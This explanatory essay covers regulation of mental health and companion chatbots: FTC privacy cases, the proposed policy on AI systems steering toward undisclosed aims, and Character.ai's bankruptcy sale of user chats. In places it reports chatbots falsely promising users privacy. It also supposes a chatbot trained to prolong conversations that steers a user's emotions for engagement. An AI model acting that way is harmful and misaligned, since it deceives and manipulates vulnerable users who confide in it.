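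BetterHelp used its questionnaire to match people with therapists, and it used their answers about past therapy to improve its advertising, so a single answer could serve both purposes. Similarly, a patient in a clinical trial may see a blood test as part of her care, though the researchers also need it for their data.

Trial participants often make this kind of mistake by misinterpreting accurate information, but BetterHelp's customers had false information, if the FTC is right. The more carefully they read the questionnaire, the more misled they would have been. Even a cynic who knew that BetterHelp wanted her subscription could have believed a plain statement that it would never share her email address. BetterHelp could have corrected the mistake just by keeping its promises or no longer making them, without any change in how people think about therapy.

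The case gives better evidence that the difference mattered to people. After the news reports, one customer wrote that she had not consented to "ads targeting my mental health 'weakness'", and another called the company untrustworthy. The FTC quotes only a few of the "numerous" customer complaints and gives no total. In its legal complaint, the agency also argues that customers paid more than they would have if they had known, but it doesn't estimate how much more.

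### What carries over to chatbots

The advertising tools work the same way whether a human or a chatbot provides the support. If Mary gives her email address to a chatbot for depression and the company uploads a hash of it to Facebook, Facebook can learn that she probably wanted help with depression. Chatbot companies also have the same financial incentive, because a subscription app can find new customers more cheaply with a list of existing ones. This is not evidence that any particular chatbot company does what BetterHelp allegedly did.

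Since September 2025, Meta has blocked Facebook advertisers from using audiences that suggest a specific health condition, such as arthritis or diabetes. This should stop an advertiser from openly targeting a list of people with depression. Meta's guides for advertisers don't explain how it checks audiences, so it is unclear whether it would catch a list with a name like "AddToWishlist".

The advertisers never got BetterHelp customers' conversations with their therapists, who had professional duties of confidentiality. That limit is harder to apply to a chatbot, which has no such duties and whose users type their most private thoughts directly into the company's product. A promise to keep those thoughts "between you and your counselor" would mean little, since the counselor is the company's own software.

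The FTC did not accuse BetterHelp of prolonging therapy or making it hard to leave, so the case also can't support the claim that wellness chatbots are designed to keep people talking. A user who is right about how a chatbot uses her data could still be wrong about why it sends her a reminder every evening.

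## What regulators have charged, and what the charges leave out

Like the BetterHelp case, most other cases against mental health and companion apps concern data, partly because a US regulator can prove deception most easily when a company has put something false in writing. A company that never says whose interests its reminders serve is much harder to charge.

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress, and lawyers still argue from it. The test has three parts:

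1. A claim, an omission or a practice must be likely to mislead. The FTC doesn't have to prove that it fooled anyone in particular, and the company's motive makes no difference.
2. It must be likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably. If a company sells to a particular group, such as terminally ill people, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Companies don't answer for every odd reading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but misleading a significant minority of reasonable people is enough.
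3. It must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material. It also takes people's preferences as given, so a customer doesn't need a good reason for caring.

### Two invented apps

Suppose an app called Larkmind tells new users, "We never share your answers with advertisers," and a tracking pixel then sends their answers to Facebook. An investigator can show that the statement is false just by comparing it with the data sent. Reasonable people believe a plain statement, and the FTC presumes that it mattered to them. The FTC doesn't need to find out what users thought about Larkmind's motives.

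Another app, Duskwell, makes no promise about data. Its sign-up page shows a sunrise and the words "Here for you, day and night." Duskwell discloses in a 15-page privacy policy, which almost nobody opens, that it uses people's answers for advertising and their activity "to improve engagement."

Under the 1983 letter, fine print can't correct a misleading impression, so the FTC could argue that an app that asks about panic attacks implies that it will keep the answers private. But the letter also says that "not all omissions are deceptive", even when the missing information would help consumers. When a claim is only implied, the FTC may need evidence of how people understood it. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska because its own lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. Duskwell's users may well assume that their answers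 are private, but the FTC might need a survey or testimony to prove it.

Suppose Duskwell moves everything about data onto a clear screen that each new user must read and accept. A woman reads and accepts it, and the app starts reminding her to check in at nine every evening. Duskwell tested several hours and kept the one that lost the fewest subscribers, but she assumes a psychologist chose it because evenings are hard for anxious people. The company has told her nothing false and has her consent for every use of her data. She still has a purpose misconception, much like the trial participant who could define randomization but expected someone to choose her medication for her.

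The FTC would struggle to charge Duskwell over the reminder. The letter lists a product's "purpose" among the things presumed material, but its example is an air conditioner maker's claim about cooling on extra hot days. "Purpose" there means what the product does for the buyer, not what its designers were trying to increase.

An old case against Encyclopaedia Britannica is a closer precedent. The FTC found that sales representatives had deceived people about why they were contacting them, even though customers learned the truth before buying anything. The FTC (2016) has applied similar reasoning to advertisements that look like news or other non-commercial material. Both concern sales pitches disguised as something else. A reminder presented as coming from a worried clinician would fit, but "Time to check in" probably wouldn't, unless the FTC could show that reasonable users took it for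 clinical advice and would otherwise have ignored it.

The FTC can also charge a practice as unfair, without showing that it misled anyone. It must then show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Sending reminders would not meet this test if users could turn them off, because they could reasonably avoid any injury. A chatbot that made lonely people dependent on it might meet the test, but the FTC would need stronger evidence of injury than the small average changes in the four-week ChatGPT study.

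### Cerebral, Monument and Replika

Three actions since the BetterHelp case, involving Cerebral, Monument and Luka, show how far regulators' powers extend. Cerebral, a US company that investors once valued at $4.8 billion, connects subscribers with human therapists and prescribers. Monument offers online treatment for alcohol addiction. Luka makes the companion chatbot Replika.

| Company | What it promised | What the regulator alleged or found | Outcome |
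|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral (FTC, 2024) | No use of health information for marketing without consent; "Cancel anytime" | Shared data on nearly 3.2 million people through tracking tools; made canceling slow and difficult | Nearly $5.1 million for refunds, a $2 million penalty, a ban on using data for most advertising, and an easy way to cancel |
| Monument (FTC, 2024) | To keep health information confidential | Gave it to advertising platforms, including Meta and Google, without consent | A ban on sharing health information for advertising; a $2.5 million penalty, suspended because Monument could not pay |
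| Luka (Italian data protection authority, 2025) | The case did not depend on a promise | Inadequate age checks, insufficient legal basis for processing data, and poor transparency | A €5 million fine |

The two FTC cases closely resemble BetterHelp's. HealthITSecurity notes that the agency announced them in the same month. The FTC suspended $8 million of Cerebral's $10 million penalty because the company could not pay. In the *Joint Stipulation for Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2024), Cerebral neither admitted nor denied the allegations and gave up its right to appeal. Its former chief executive, Kyle Robertson, did not join the settlement. The government later added another former executive and several other telehealth companies to the suit, according to the Justice Department's *United States Sues Telehealth Providers and Executives for Unfair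 and Deceptive Conduct*. The FTC still listed the case as pending in September 2026.

Some of the privacy failures did not involve tracking. In July 2022 Cerebral mailed about 6,100 patients postcards inviting them to join a research study. The postcards were sent without envelopes, so anyone who handled the mail could see that the patients were in treatment.

The allegations about canceling matter more to the question of hidden purposes, because investigators obtained internal messages about what managers wanted to achieve. The Justice Department filed *The United States' Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalties* (2024) after the FTC referred the case. The complaint alleges that Cerebral added a button in April 2020 that let subscribers cancel online. Robertson complained that it was "really easy to keep hitting 'Continue with cancellation'" and that churn had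 "gotten much worse." He told employees to find out which process was best "for minimizing churn", and the company removed the button after about two weeks.

For most of the next two years, people who wanted to leave had to email a particular address, which changed several times. From October 2020, Cerebral sent them a questionnaire that could include questions about why they were leaving, whether they would get treatment elsewhere and whether a discount would change their minds. Staff sometimes contacted people who had completed it to try again to persuade them to stay. According to the complaint, Cerebral made more than 56,000 charges to people who had already asked to cancel and finished the questionnaire. Cerebral collected over $8 million in total after customers had asked to leave, and it never refunded a substantial part of this.

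Cerebral brought the button back in May 2022, after Robertson left. Someone at Cerebral predicted in an internal message that cancellation requests and voluntary churn would rise by 5–20%, and called the increase "somewhat unavoidable" because the company wanted to comply with the law.

If the messages are accurate, Cerebral compared an easy cancellation process with a hard one, saw that the hard one kept more subscribers, and chose it for that reason. Outsiders rarely get evidence this direct about a wellness app. But the government could charge Cerebral over it only because the company had promised that people could "cancel anytime" and because a US law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, requires a simple way to stop recurring charges. No similar law requires a company to time its reminders for the user's benefit. The government's charges also cover only privacy, security and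 billing, not whether Cerebral's clinicians kept people in treatment longer than they needed.

Cerebral's order addresses purposes only for data, barring the company from misrepresenting why it collects, uses or shares personal information. As with BetterHelp, a clause in a privacy policy doesn't count as consent, and neither does agreement that Cerebral gets through a design that impairs people's ability to choose. Cerebral also had to tell its users about the case, and in its *Notice to Consumers* it promises outside audits on the same schedule as BetterHelp's. A company could follow all these terms and still choose the reminder that keeps the most subscribers.

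The Italian action against Luka is based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for handling personal data and to tell people what it will use the data for, so a regulator can fine a company that never made a false promise. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Italian authority was particularly concerned about minors. The regulation comes closer than US law to making a company state its purposes, but a phrase like "to improve the service" could cover both testing whether users feel better and testing whether they keep using the chatbot.

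Mills also describes a 67-page complaint about Replika that three organizations sent to the FTC in January 2025. They alleged fake testimonials, manipulative offers of paid features and design choices that took advantage of vulnerable users. These allegations are closer to the claim of a hidden commercial purpose than anything in the table. However, outside groups can send the FTC a complaint about any company, and such a complaint is a request for an investigation, not a charge by the agency.

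### The health-app breach policy

In September 2026 the FTC withdrew a policy on health apps but kept the Health Breach Notification Rule, the separate regulation that requires companies to notify customers. Some of the coverage made the change sound larger than it was. *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the vote was unanimous. Every commissioner was by then a Republican appointee.

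In the withdrawn document, *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021), the FTC interpreted that rule to cover many health apps outside HIPAA. Under this interpretation, an app could commit a "breach of security" by sharing health information without the user's authorization, even without a hack. The FTC then wrote both points into the amended *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024), which took effect on July 29, 2024. *Rescission of Policy Statement* (2026) cites the amendment as one reason for withdrawing the earlier document, along with the document's "minimal benefit" and President Trump's policy of deregulation.

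A company that has a breach of security, as the rule defines it, must notify the people affected and the FTC, and sometimes the media. The FTC says the company must send these notices within 60 days of discovering the breach, and that they must normally name any outside company that acquired the data. For Larkmind, that would mean telling its users that Facebook had their answers. One example of an unauthorized disclosure, according to JD Supra, is sharing data in a way that contradicts the company's own statements.

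The rule covers only electronic health records that can draw information from more than one source, such as an app that combines what a user types with data from a fitness tracker. A mood diary that takes in only the user's own entries may fall outside it, and so may a companion chatbot that offers friendship but no health service. The rule is also politically vulnerable, since the FTC adopted the 2024 version by three votes to two and Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chairman, voted against it. The general ban on deception still applies to all these products, and some states have added laws on companion chatbots.

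Duskwell would not have to send a notice about the nine o'clock reminder, because the rule protects people from disclosures they did not authorize, and the woman authorized every disclosure.

### What Texas and the FTC have asked

Two official inquiries go beyond privacy. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced an investigation of Meta and Character.ai in August 2025 over chatbots presented as mental health tools. Mills dates the Character.ai investigation to March 2026 and says it concerns "deceptive AI mental health services targeting children". If a chatbot claims to be a licensed therapist, the theory fits the deception test fairly well, because the claim is express and false. But a child who believes the claim is mainly mistaken about the chatbot's capabilities. Paxton could win a case over that claim without showing what the companies designed their chatbots to achieve.

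In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots, including questions about their design: Alphabet, Character Technologies (which makes Character.ai), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave them 45 days to reply under oath.

Several of the questions ask for the kind of evidence that a critic would need:

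- how the company makes money from each product, including any link it has found between income and how much people use the product
- its plans to make chat sessions longer or more frequent, including what it told investors
- which features it designed to do this, and which ones did it anyway
- how many sessions people have each day, how long each one lasts, and how many minutes people spend per day and per month

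The FTC asked for the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile of the usage figures. Only one user in twenty exceeds the 95th percentile. A company could truthfully report that its typical user chats for ten minutes a day even if one in twenty chats for four hours, and those heavy users are the most likely to have become dependent.

The order also covers safety measures that a company considered and rejected, and its reasons for rejecting them. If a company dropped a break reminder because it shortened sessions, its answer should include that. The FTC also asked for the instructions behind the 25 most popular characters in each age group. De Freitas and colleagues did not have this kind of evidence for their audit of goodbyes.

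These questions do not show that any company did anything wrong. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, and its announcement mostly concerns risks to children and teenagers. None of the seven companies is mainly a wellness business, so the answers may reveal little about the apps that most resemble medical care.

The public may wait years for results. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. Under the 2025 orders, the agency will report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form. A future report could therefore reveal, without naming any companies, that some choose features to lengthen sessions.

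### Would the FTC's theory of steering cover commercial aims?

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on AI companies that steer their systems' answers toward undisclosed aims. This is close to the idea of a purpose misconception, but the FTC (2026) was concerned with ideological aims. An executive order from President Trump had told it to address state laws that require companies to alter AI systems' "truthful outputs," and it cites Colorado's AI law as an example.

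Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, sets out the reasoning. AI companies have claimed, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate and useful answers, and consumers reasonably expect this. A company that deliberately designs its system to pursue a different, undisclosed aim may therefore deceive them. Mistakes caused by the limits of the technology generally don't count as deception. A company can avoid liability by disclosing the aim prominently enough to change what people expect.

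This reasoning does not require the aim to be political. Inside Privacy describes the proposal as covering "ideological or other objectives". Suppose a woman asks a companion chatbot whether she should spend the weekend with her sister. The developers have trained it to give replies that prolong conversations, so it brings up the sisters' last quarrel and asks how she feels about it. She thinks the advice is meant for her good. The company chose the aim, did not disclose it, and profits from an answer she might have ignored if she had known about it.

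The theory would cover less than a critic of wellness apps might hope, though. It concerns the content of a system's answers, so it might not apply to reminders or a difficult cancellation process. A company could also argue that its chatbot had picked up clingy language from novels, which looks more like a limit of the technology than a design choice. The proposal also allows that AI systems serve several aims at once and that consumers often expect this, so Duskwell could reply that everyone knows companies want to keep their subscribers.

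That reply raises a question of evidence that the FTC has not answered. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that people deserve to know when a system has aims they wouldn't expect. But he objects that the FTC infers those expectations from slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which the 1983 letter would treat as harmless exaggeration. The agency also cites a figure that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. Sayyed points out that this shows that people rely on AI, not what they believe about how companies train it. Heavy use of a wellness app likewise doesn't show that users think its designers put them first.

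Sayyed also thinks the FTC applies its principle selectively. The agency's examples of suspect aims include "equity" and "left-wing ideology," but it exempts some safety limits without explaining why consumers would expect them. He argues that any undisclosed aim should count only if there is evidence that consumers expected something else and that the difference matters to them. That test would clearly cover commercial aims.

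Other critics reject the proposal altogether. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that it violates the US constitution's protection of free speech, and compare it to a federal agency telling newspapers to drop any undisclosed ideology or print a prominent disclaimer. They also argue that "accuracy" makes sense as a standard for a single fact but not for a whole language model, because developers have to make choices about tone, values and priorities to get a usable chatbot, and there is no neutral version to return to. Sayyed makes a similar point about marriage advice, where many different answers are reasonable.

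These are strong objections to a government agency judging which answers are ideologically distorted, but they have less force against requiring a company to disclose a commercial aim. The company's own records would show whether it ranked replies by how likely the woman was to keep talking, and nobody would have to decide whether she should visit her sister. Both comments accept that the government can sometimes require companies to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about a product, and "we favor replies that keep you chatting" seems to be such a fact. A company might still argue that its choice of replies is protected expression, and the Supreme Court has not decided how far that protection extends to AI training.

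The three groups suggest requiring companies to publish their system prompts, the written instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. This would expose an instruction to keep users talking when they say goodbye, but not a reward model like Chai's, which needs no written instruction about engagement.

The public comment period closed on July 31, 2026. Even a final policy statement would not have the force of law, so the FTC would still have to prove deception case by case. Sayyed recommends that the agency gather evidence on what companies claim and what consumers expect before it finalizes the statement, possibly using the same authority it used to study the seven chatbot companies.

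## Chat records as training material and property for sale

BetterHelp gave Facebook its customers' email addresses and some of their questionnaire answers, but not their conversations with therapists. A chatbot company usually stores both sides of every conversation on its own servers. When the company behind Character.ai went bankrupt in October 2026, it offered its users' chats for sale with the rest of the business. A bankrupt company sells whatever it has left, so the sale doesn't prove that the company had wanted the data all along, though critics could take it that way.

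### What a chat record holds

An intake form asks everyone the same questions once. A woman who ticks "yes" beside a question about past therapy knowingly discloses one fact. Over several months with a chatbot, the same woman may describe the argument that ended her marriage, name the sister who took her husband's side, complain about her manager and mention the street she is moving to. Her record also shows what time of night she wrote and which replies kept her writing. It includes information about her sister and her manager, who never agreed to its collection.

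People talk with Character.ai's characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The app has 12 million monthly users worldwide, who spend an average of two hours a day on it, according to a Justice Department filing cited in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The company links each chat to the user's profile and IP address and gives a risk score to users it has flagged. Removing names wouldn't make these records anonymous. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that many people don't realize how easily months of detailed chats can identify them.

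### Running the chatbot, training it and selling it

A language model keeps no memory of a user between messages, so the app has to send it the earlier conversation, or a summary, with each new message. If the woman wants the chatbot to remember her sister's name next week, the company must keep a record of it. Using the record this way serves her directly, and she probably expects it.

Training changes the model's internal numbers, called parameters. Developers can adjust them until the model better predicts each next message in old conversations, or they can use people's reactions as a score, as Chai did. Either way, the woman's messages affect how the chatbot talks to strangers. According to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026), Character.ai discloses that it trains its models on users' interactions and that the data may contain personal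 information. A company can run a chatbot without training on everyone's chats. OpenAI, for example, has let ChatGPT users opt out since 2023.

Training is also hard to undo. Jones points out that a model may retain personal information after the company deletes the original chats, and that other people can sometimes recover that information. The FTC has therefore made some companies destroy their models. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to delete children's data and any models or algorithms they had built with it. The FTC also ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete models built with biometric information, such as face data.

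A company can also transfer chats to a buyer. Privacy policies commonly include a clause that allows the company to pass on personal information if someone buys the business. A lawyer can add this clause as a precaution when nobody plans to sell, so it is weak evidence of a company's aims. But the user agrees to the transfer years in advance, before she has written most of what the company will later pass on.

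### What Character.ai's users could have read

A careful user who wanted to know who would see her chats could have found several answers.

| Where | What it told her | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| A therapist character, in a test by two consumer groups | Anything she shared would stay "just between you and me" | Jones |
| The chatbot, when someone asked whether chats were private | It would not share them without her "explicit permission" | Smalley |
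| Privacy policy, on selling data | "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" | Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) |
| Privacy policy, on a sale of the company | The company may transfer personal information | Smalley |

The model generated the first two answers, and there is no evidence that anyone at the company wrote them. But asking the chatbot is sensible if it presents itself as a therapist, and it made a promise it had no power to keep. Such promises are harder for the FTC to find than the false ones BetterHelp published on its website, because a chatbot can make a different promise to every user.

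The two lines in the policy are compatible only if "sell" excludes selling the whole business. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous." It also noted that the company had updated the policy on July 1, 2026, while trying to sell its assets. The office asked the company to show whether earlier versions had mentioned a transfer and how it had told users about changes. US bankruptcy law generally holds a company to the privacy policy it had on the day it filed. If the company added or widened the transfer clause in July, terms only a few months old would therefore govern what people had confided to its chatbots over years.

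### From the filing to the auction

Character Technologies, which runs Character.ai, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it deals with its debts. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and several families had sued it over suicides and other harms to users. Two days later, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale should protect users. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) mentions chats about mental health and relationships, some with characters that presented themselves as psychologists or doctors.

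On October 27 the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman. The ombudsman is an independent expert who advises the judge on whether a company may sell personal data and on what terms. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that at a hearing on October 30 the judge, Brendan Shannon, did not require an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one. The states kept pressing, and the US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman on November 18.

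By then Character.ai had an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the bidder's founders registered it in Delaware on November 13, one day before Character.ai chose it. Character.ai asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the judge approved the opening bid only on condition that Character.ai name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

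In late November, a coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the sale. They counted more than 21 million US accounts whose chats were for sale, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

The auction took place on December 1, and the next day the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid worth over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney separately won a permanent license to some of the company's technology for $20 million. Neither sale was final as of December 5. Judge Shannon is due to consider both at a hearing on December 7 and 8.

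### The states' objections and the company's answers

The states' main complaint was that the buyer could do almost anything with the chats. Under the November terms, the buyer would not have to follow Character.ai's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, and it could sell the chats again without telling users or the court. The states also argued that bankruptcy doesn't suspend other laws, such as the federal rule that companies need a parent's permission to share information about children under 13.

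The signed contract largely supports their reading. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes a 60-page agreement that requires the court to approve the transfer "without requiring any further consent of any third parties." Character.ai made the buyer some promises about privacy and user consent, but these lapse when the sale closes. The buyer made no promises about how it would treat users afterwards, and the contract requires that the court's order impose no duties the buyer hasn't accepted.

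Character.ai argues that its privacy policy already permits the transfer. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that, after filing for bankruptcy, the company also told users that the policy still protected their information and reminded them that they could delete their accounts or download their data. Both statements could be true when made, but users would have little protection after the sale if the buyer need not follow the policy. Users can protect themselves by deleting their accounts before the sale closes, but only if they hear about it in time.

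After the auction, the company denied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the deal was "a sale of user data to a data buyer." It said that Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running, and that the chats had to move so that people could still reach their characters and histories. It also said that the buyer was committed to high privacy standards and would receive no accounts or data of users under 18.

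That answers much of the states' objection, since they had asked the court to exclude children's chats from any sale, but it may leave gaps. Someone who joined at 16 and is now 19 no longer has an under-18 account, but the states also wanted the chats she wrote as a minor excluded. Some children give a false age. And if the company trained its models on children's chats, the buyer will get whatever the models learned from those chats.

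Continuity is a good argument for transferring the chats of people who still use the app. If a clinic changes hands, most patients want the new owner to have their records, and someone who has talked to the same character for a year may be upset to lose it. But the company can't use this argument for people who have stopped using the app for good. Excluding minors, the sale involves about 19 million US accounts, while the app has 12 million monthly users worldwide. If each person has one account, at least 7 million of those accounts belong to adults who don't use the app in a typical month, though some may come back.

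Asking each user for permission would separate the two groups, because people who wanted to continue could agree when they next logged in. In the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe, the privacy ombudsman recommended this kind of opt-in consent, according to Midpage (2025), a legal research service. 23andMe had also warned customers in its privacy statement that it might transfer their data in a sale. The judge approved the sale without requiring new consent from every customer. The buyer, a nonprofit set up by 23andMe's co-founder, had agreed to keep the company's privacy commitments. Smirks and Pangs made no such agreement in its November contract.

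### What the price covers

The bids were for the whole consumer business, including the Character.ai brand, the website and apps, the AI models, 58 contracts for servers and other infrastructure, and the user accounts. The reported price of $10 million is a single sum for all of it, though some headlines made it sound as if someone had bought just the chats for that amount.

Dividing $24.7 million by the number of adult US accounts gives a rough ceiling of about $1.30 per account for the chats, and less if we count users in other countries. This assumes that the brand, the apps and the models were worth nothing, so the true figure could be far lower. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license that excludes the app and the chat histories, so at least one buyer put a high value on the technology without them.

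The chats could still be valuable to the buyer despite the low price. The business it is taking over was losing the equivalent of the cash price about every three months, and any buyer would subtract expected losses from its bid. The cash offer also more than doubled between the opening bid and the auction, even though the final terms exclude the minors' accounts that the states had counted. That suggests the bidders were not competing for the children's chats, but the presence of a rival bidder is enough to explain the rise.

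The Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit chats with therapist characters, according to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026). Smirks and Pangs denies that it is selling to a data buyer, but this denial covers only its current plans. The November contract would let it change those plans or sell to someone with different ones.

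### Purpose or leftover asset

The sale of Character.ai's chats is not, by itself, good evidence of why the company collected them. The company needed money and the chats were part of the business, just as a restaurant that closes may sell its ovens without having opened to sell them. If Character.ai had set out to profit by selling conversations, it probably would have done so before it was bankrupt. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company was burning through cash even after it had made the product worse for its users.

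The company's use of the chats while it was still operating is better evidence. It trained models on them, so it used the data for more than continuing each user's conversation. When the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invested in Character.ai in 2023, it predicted that companies able to feed users' engagement back into their models would be among AI's biggest winners. This was an investor's view, not a design document, but it shows that the firm saw the chats as valuable from early on.

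Training on chats can help or hurt users, depending on what the developers reward. If they train the model to notice when someone is in danger, a user who thinks the company keeps her chats for her own good is partly right, but if they train it to prolong conversations, her chats help make the chatbot harder to leave. Character.ai's training disclosure confirms that the company trained on chats but doesn't show what it rewarded. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company used children's emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this, but no court has ruled on the claim.

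According to the states, the company told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Those records could help settle the matter, as could evidence that the company kept chats longer than the service required or designed characters to ask personal questions because the answers were useful for training.

The timing of a person's use also matters. Someone who chatted in 2023 and left had no reason to think about a bankruptcy sale, and perhaps nobody at the company did either. She wasn't wrong about the app's purpose at the time, though she may have been wrong about how much control she would keep over her chats. Someone who signed up in August 2026 was confiding in a chatbot whose owner was already looking for a buyer and had just revised its privacy policy. If she assumed her words would be used only for the conversation,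 she was already mistaken when she wrote them.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

A nonprofit can also find a commercial use for conversations. Crisis Text Line is a US charity that opened in 2013. Its human volunteers answer text messages from people in crisis at no charge. In 2018 it created a for-profit company, Loris.ai, which used data from the crisis conversations to develop software that helps customer service staff deal with upset customers. Crisis Text Line owned part of Loris, which had promised it a share of revenue.

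Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022. Crisis Text Line replied that it had removed identifying details and disclosed its data practices in its terms of service, which it linked to at the start of a conversation. It had also hoped the income would help pay for its free service. Many critics thought that someone considering suicide can't meaningfully agree to terms presented as a link. Within days, Crisis Text Line ended the data sharing and asked Loris to delete what it had received. The technology researcher danah boyd, a board member, wrote that the charity had been wrong to share the data.

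Nothing in that account suggests that the charity opened its line to gather material for customer service software, and Loris came five years later. No one reported that counselors kept people texting, or asked them different questions, for Loris's benefit. A texter who believed that her counselor was trying to help her was right, as BetterHelp's customers were about their therapists. The commercial use did not exist in 2014, but it did by 2019, and anyone who texted then believing that the charity would use her messages only to help people in crisis was wrong.

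Crisis Text Line could defend itself more like a medical researcher than Character.ai could, because it could say that Loris's revenue would help future texters. But a medical trial requires informed consent and ethics review, while Crisis Text Line relied on a link to its terms of service for consent.

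## What users believe about an app's purpose

Someone who texted Crisis Text Line in 2019 may have believed that the charity would use her messages only to help people in crisis. She may also never have thought about it, or have assumed that every organization exploits people's data and texted anyway. The argument against wellness apps depends on users believing that designers make decisions for users' good. Researchers have interviewed enough users to begin testing this premise, although they have asked much more about privacy than about designers' aims.

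### Five states of mind

Duskwell, the invented app, sends a reminder at nine every evening because it lost the fewest subscribers with reminders at that hour. It also uses people's answers for advertising, as its privacy policy discloses. Five of its users might think different things about these practices.

| State of mind | What the user thinks | Does it undermine her consent? |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about purpose | A psychologist chose nine o'clock because evenings are hard for anxious people | Yes, if the truth would have changed what she did |
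| No belief | She has never wondered why the reminder comes at nine | Sometimes, if she would have cared |
| True belief, poor estimate of risk | The company wants her subscription and her data, but nobody could harm her with a mood diary | Only if the error is large or concerns something she especially values |
| Resignation | The company uses her data, she hates it, and she thinks every other app does the same | She is informed, but her choice may not be free |
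| Informed acceptance | She knows all this and thinks the app is worth it | No |

Only the woman who credits a psychologist for the reminder has a purpose misconception. The case of the woman who has never wondered about it is harder to judge. People can agree to things without knowing every detail. For example, a gym membership is valid even if the member never asked why classes start at six. But if she would have switched the reminder off had she known the reason for it, she lacked information that mattered to her. Whether Duskwell wronged her also depends on whether the seller had a duty to tell her.

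Misjudging a risk resembles what Horng and Grady call therapeutic misestimation. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* describes a professional violinist who badly underestimates the chance that a new treatment will damage the nerves in her fingertips. Her error matters even more if she could have chosen a routine treatment without that risk. By that reasoning, the mistake about the mood diary is worse for a woman who could have seen a therapist with a duty of confidentiality than for one who had no other source of help.

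Resignation raises a different problem, because consent has to be voluntary as well as informed. A lack of options doesn't by itself invalidate consent, since a patient can validly agree to the only operation that might save her. But a surgeon can't remove the operation's risks, while Duskwell could offer the same app without advertising, perhaps at a higher price. The resigned user therefore has a fair complaint about the terms, even though she understood them.

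### Users who thought medical privacy law applied

In August and September 2024, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month (*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, 2025). They left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment materials to avoid attracting people who were already worried about it.

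Only seven of the 21 participants believed that HIPAA protected their chats, although the paper's abstract makes it sound as if participants in general did. One man reasoned that a chatbot with "a database of research" should also follow laws such as HIPAA. A woman who had signed confidentiality papers with her therapists assumed that she had accepted something similar when she agreed to ChatGPT's terms. Both were wrong, because HIPAA usually doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots. Other remarks are more ambiguous. One man said that chatbots and counselors should come under the same privacy rules, but this was at least partly his opinion of what the law ought to be.

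The study shows that this mistake happens, but not how common it is. Even if the 21 had been a random sample of users, seven out of 21 would be compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 57%.

Users can also be wrong about the law without being wrong about an app's purpose. HIPAA binds private hospitals, which want to make money too, so someone could believe it covers ChatGPT and still know that OpenAI wants her subscription. A few participants came closer to a purpose misconception. The man who mentioned the database thought any mental health data the company collected "could only be used for good". A woman who used Snapchat's chatbot believed nobody was really using what she wrote.

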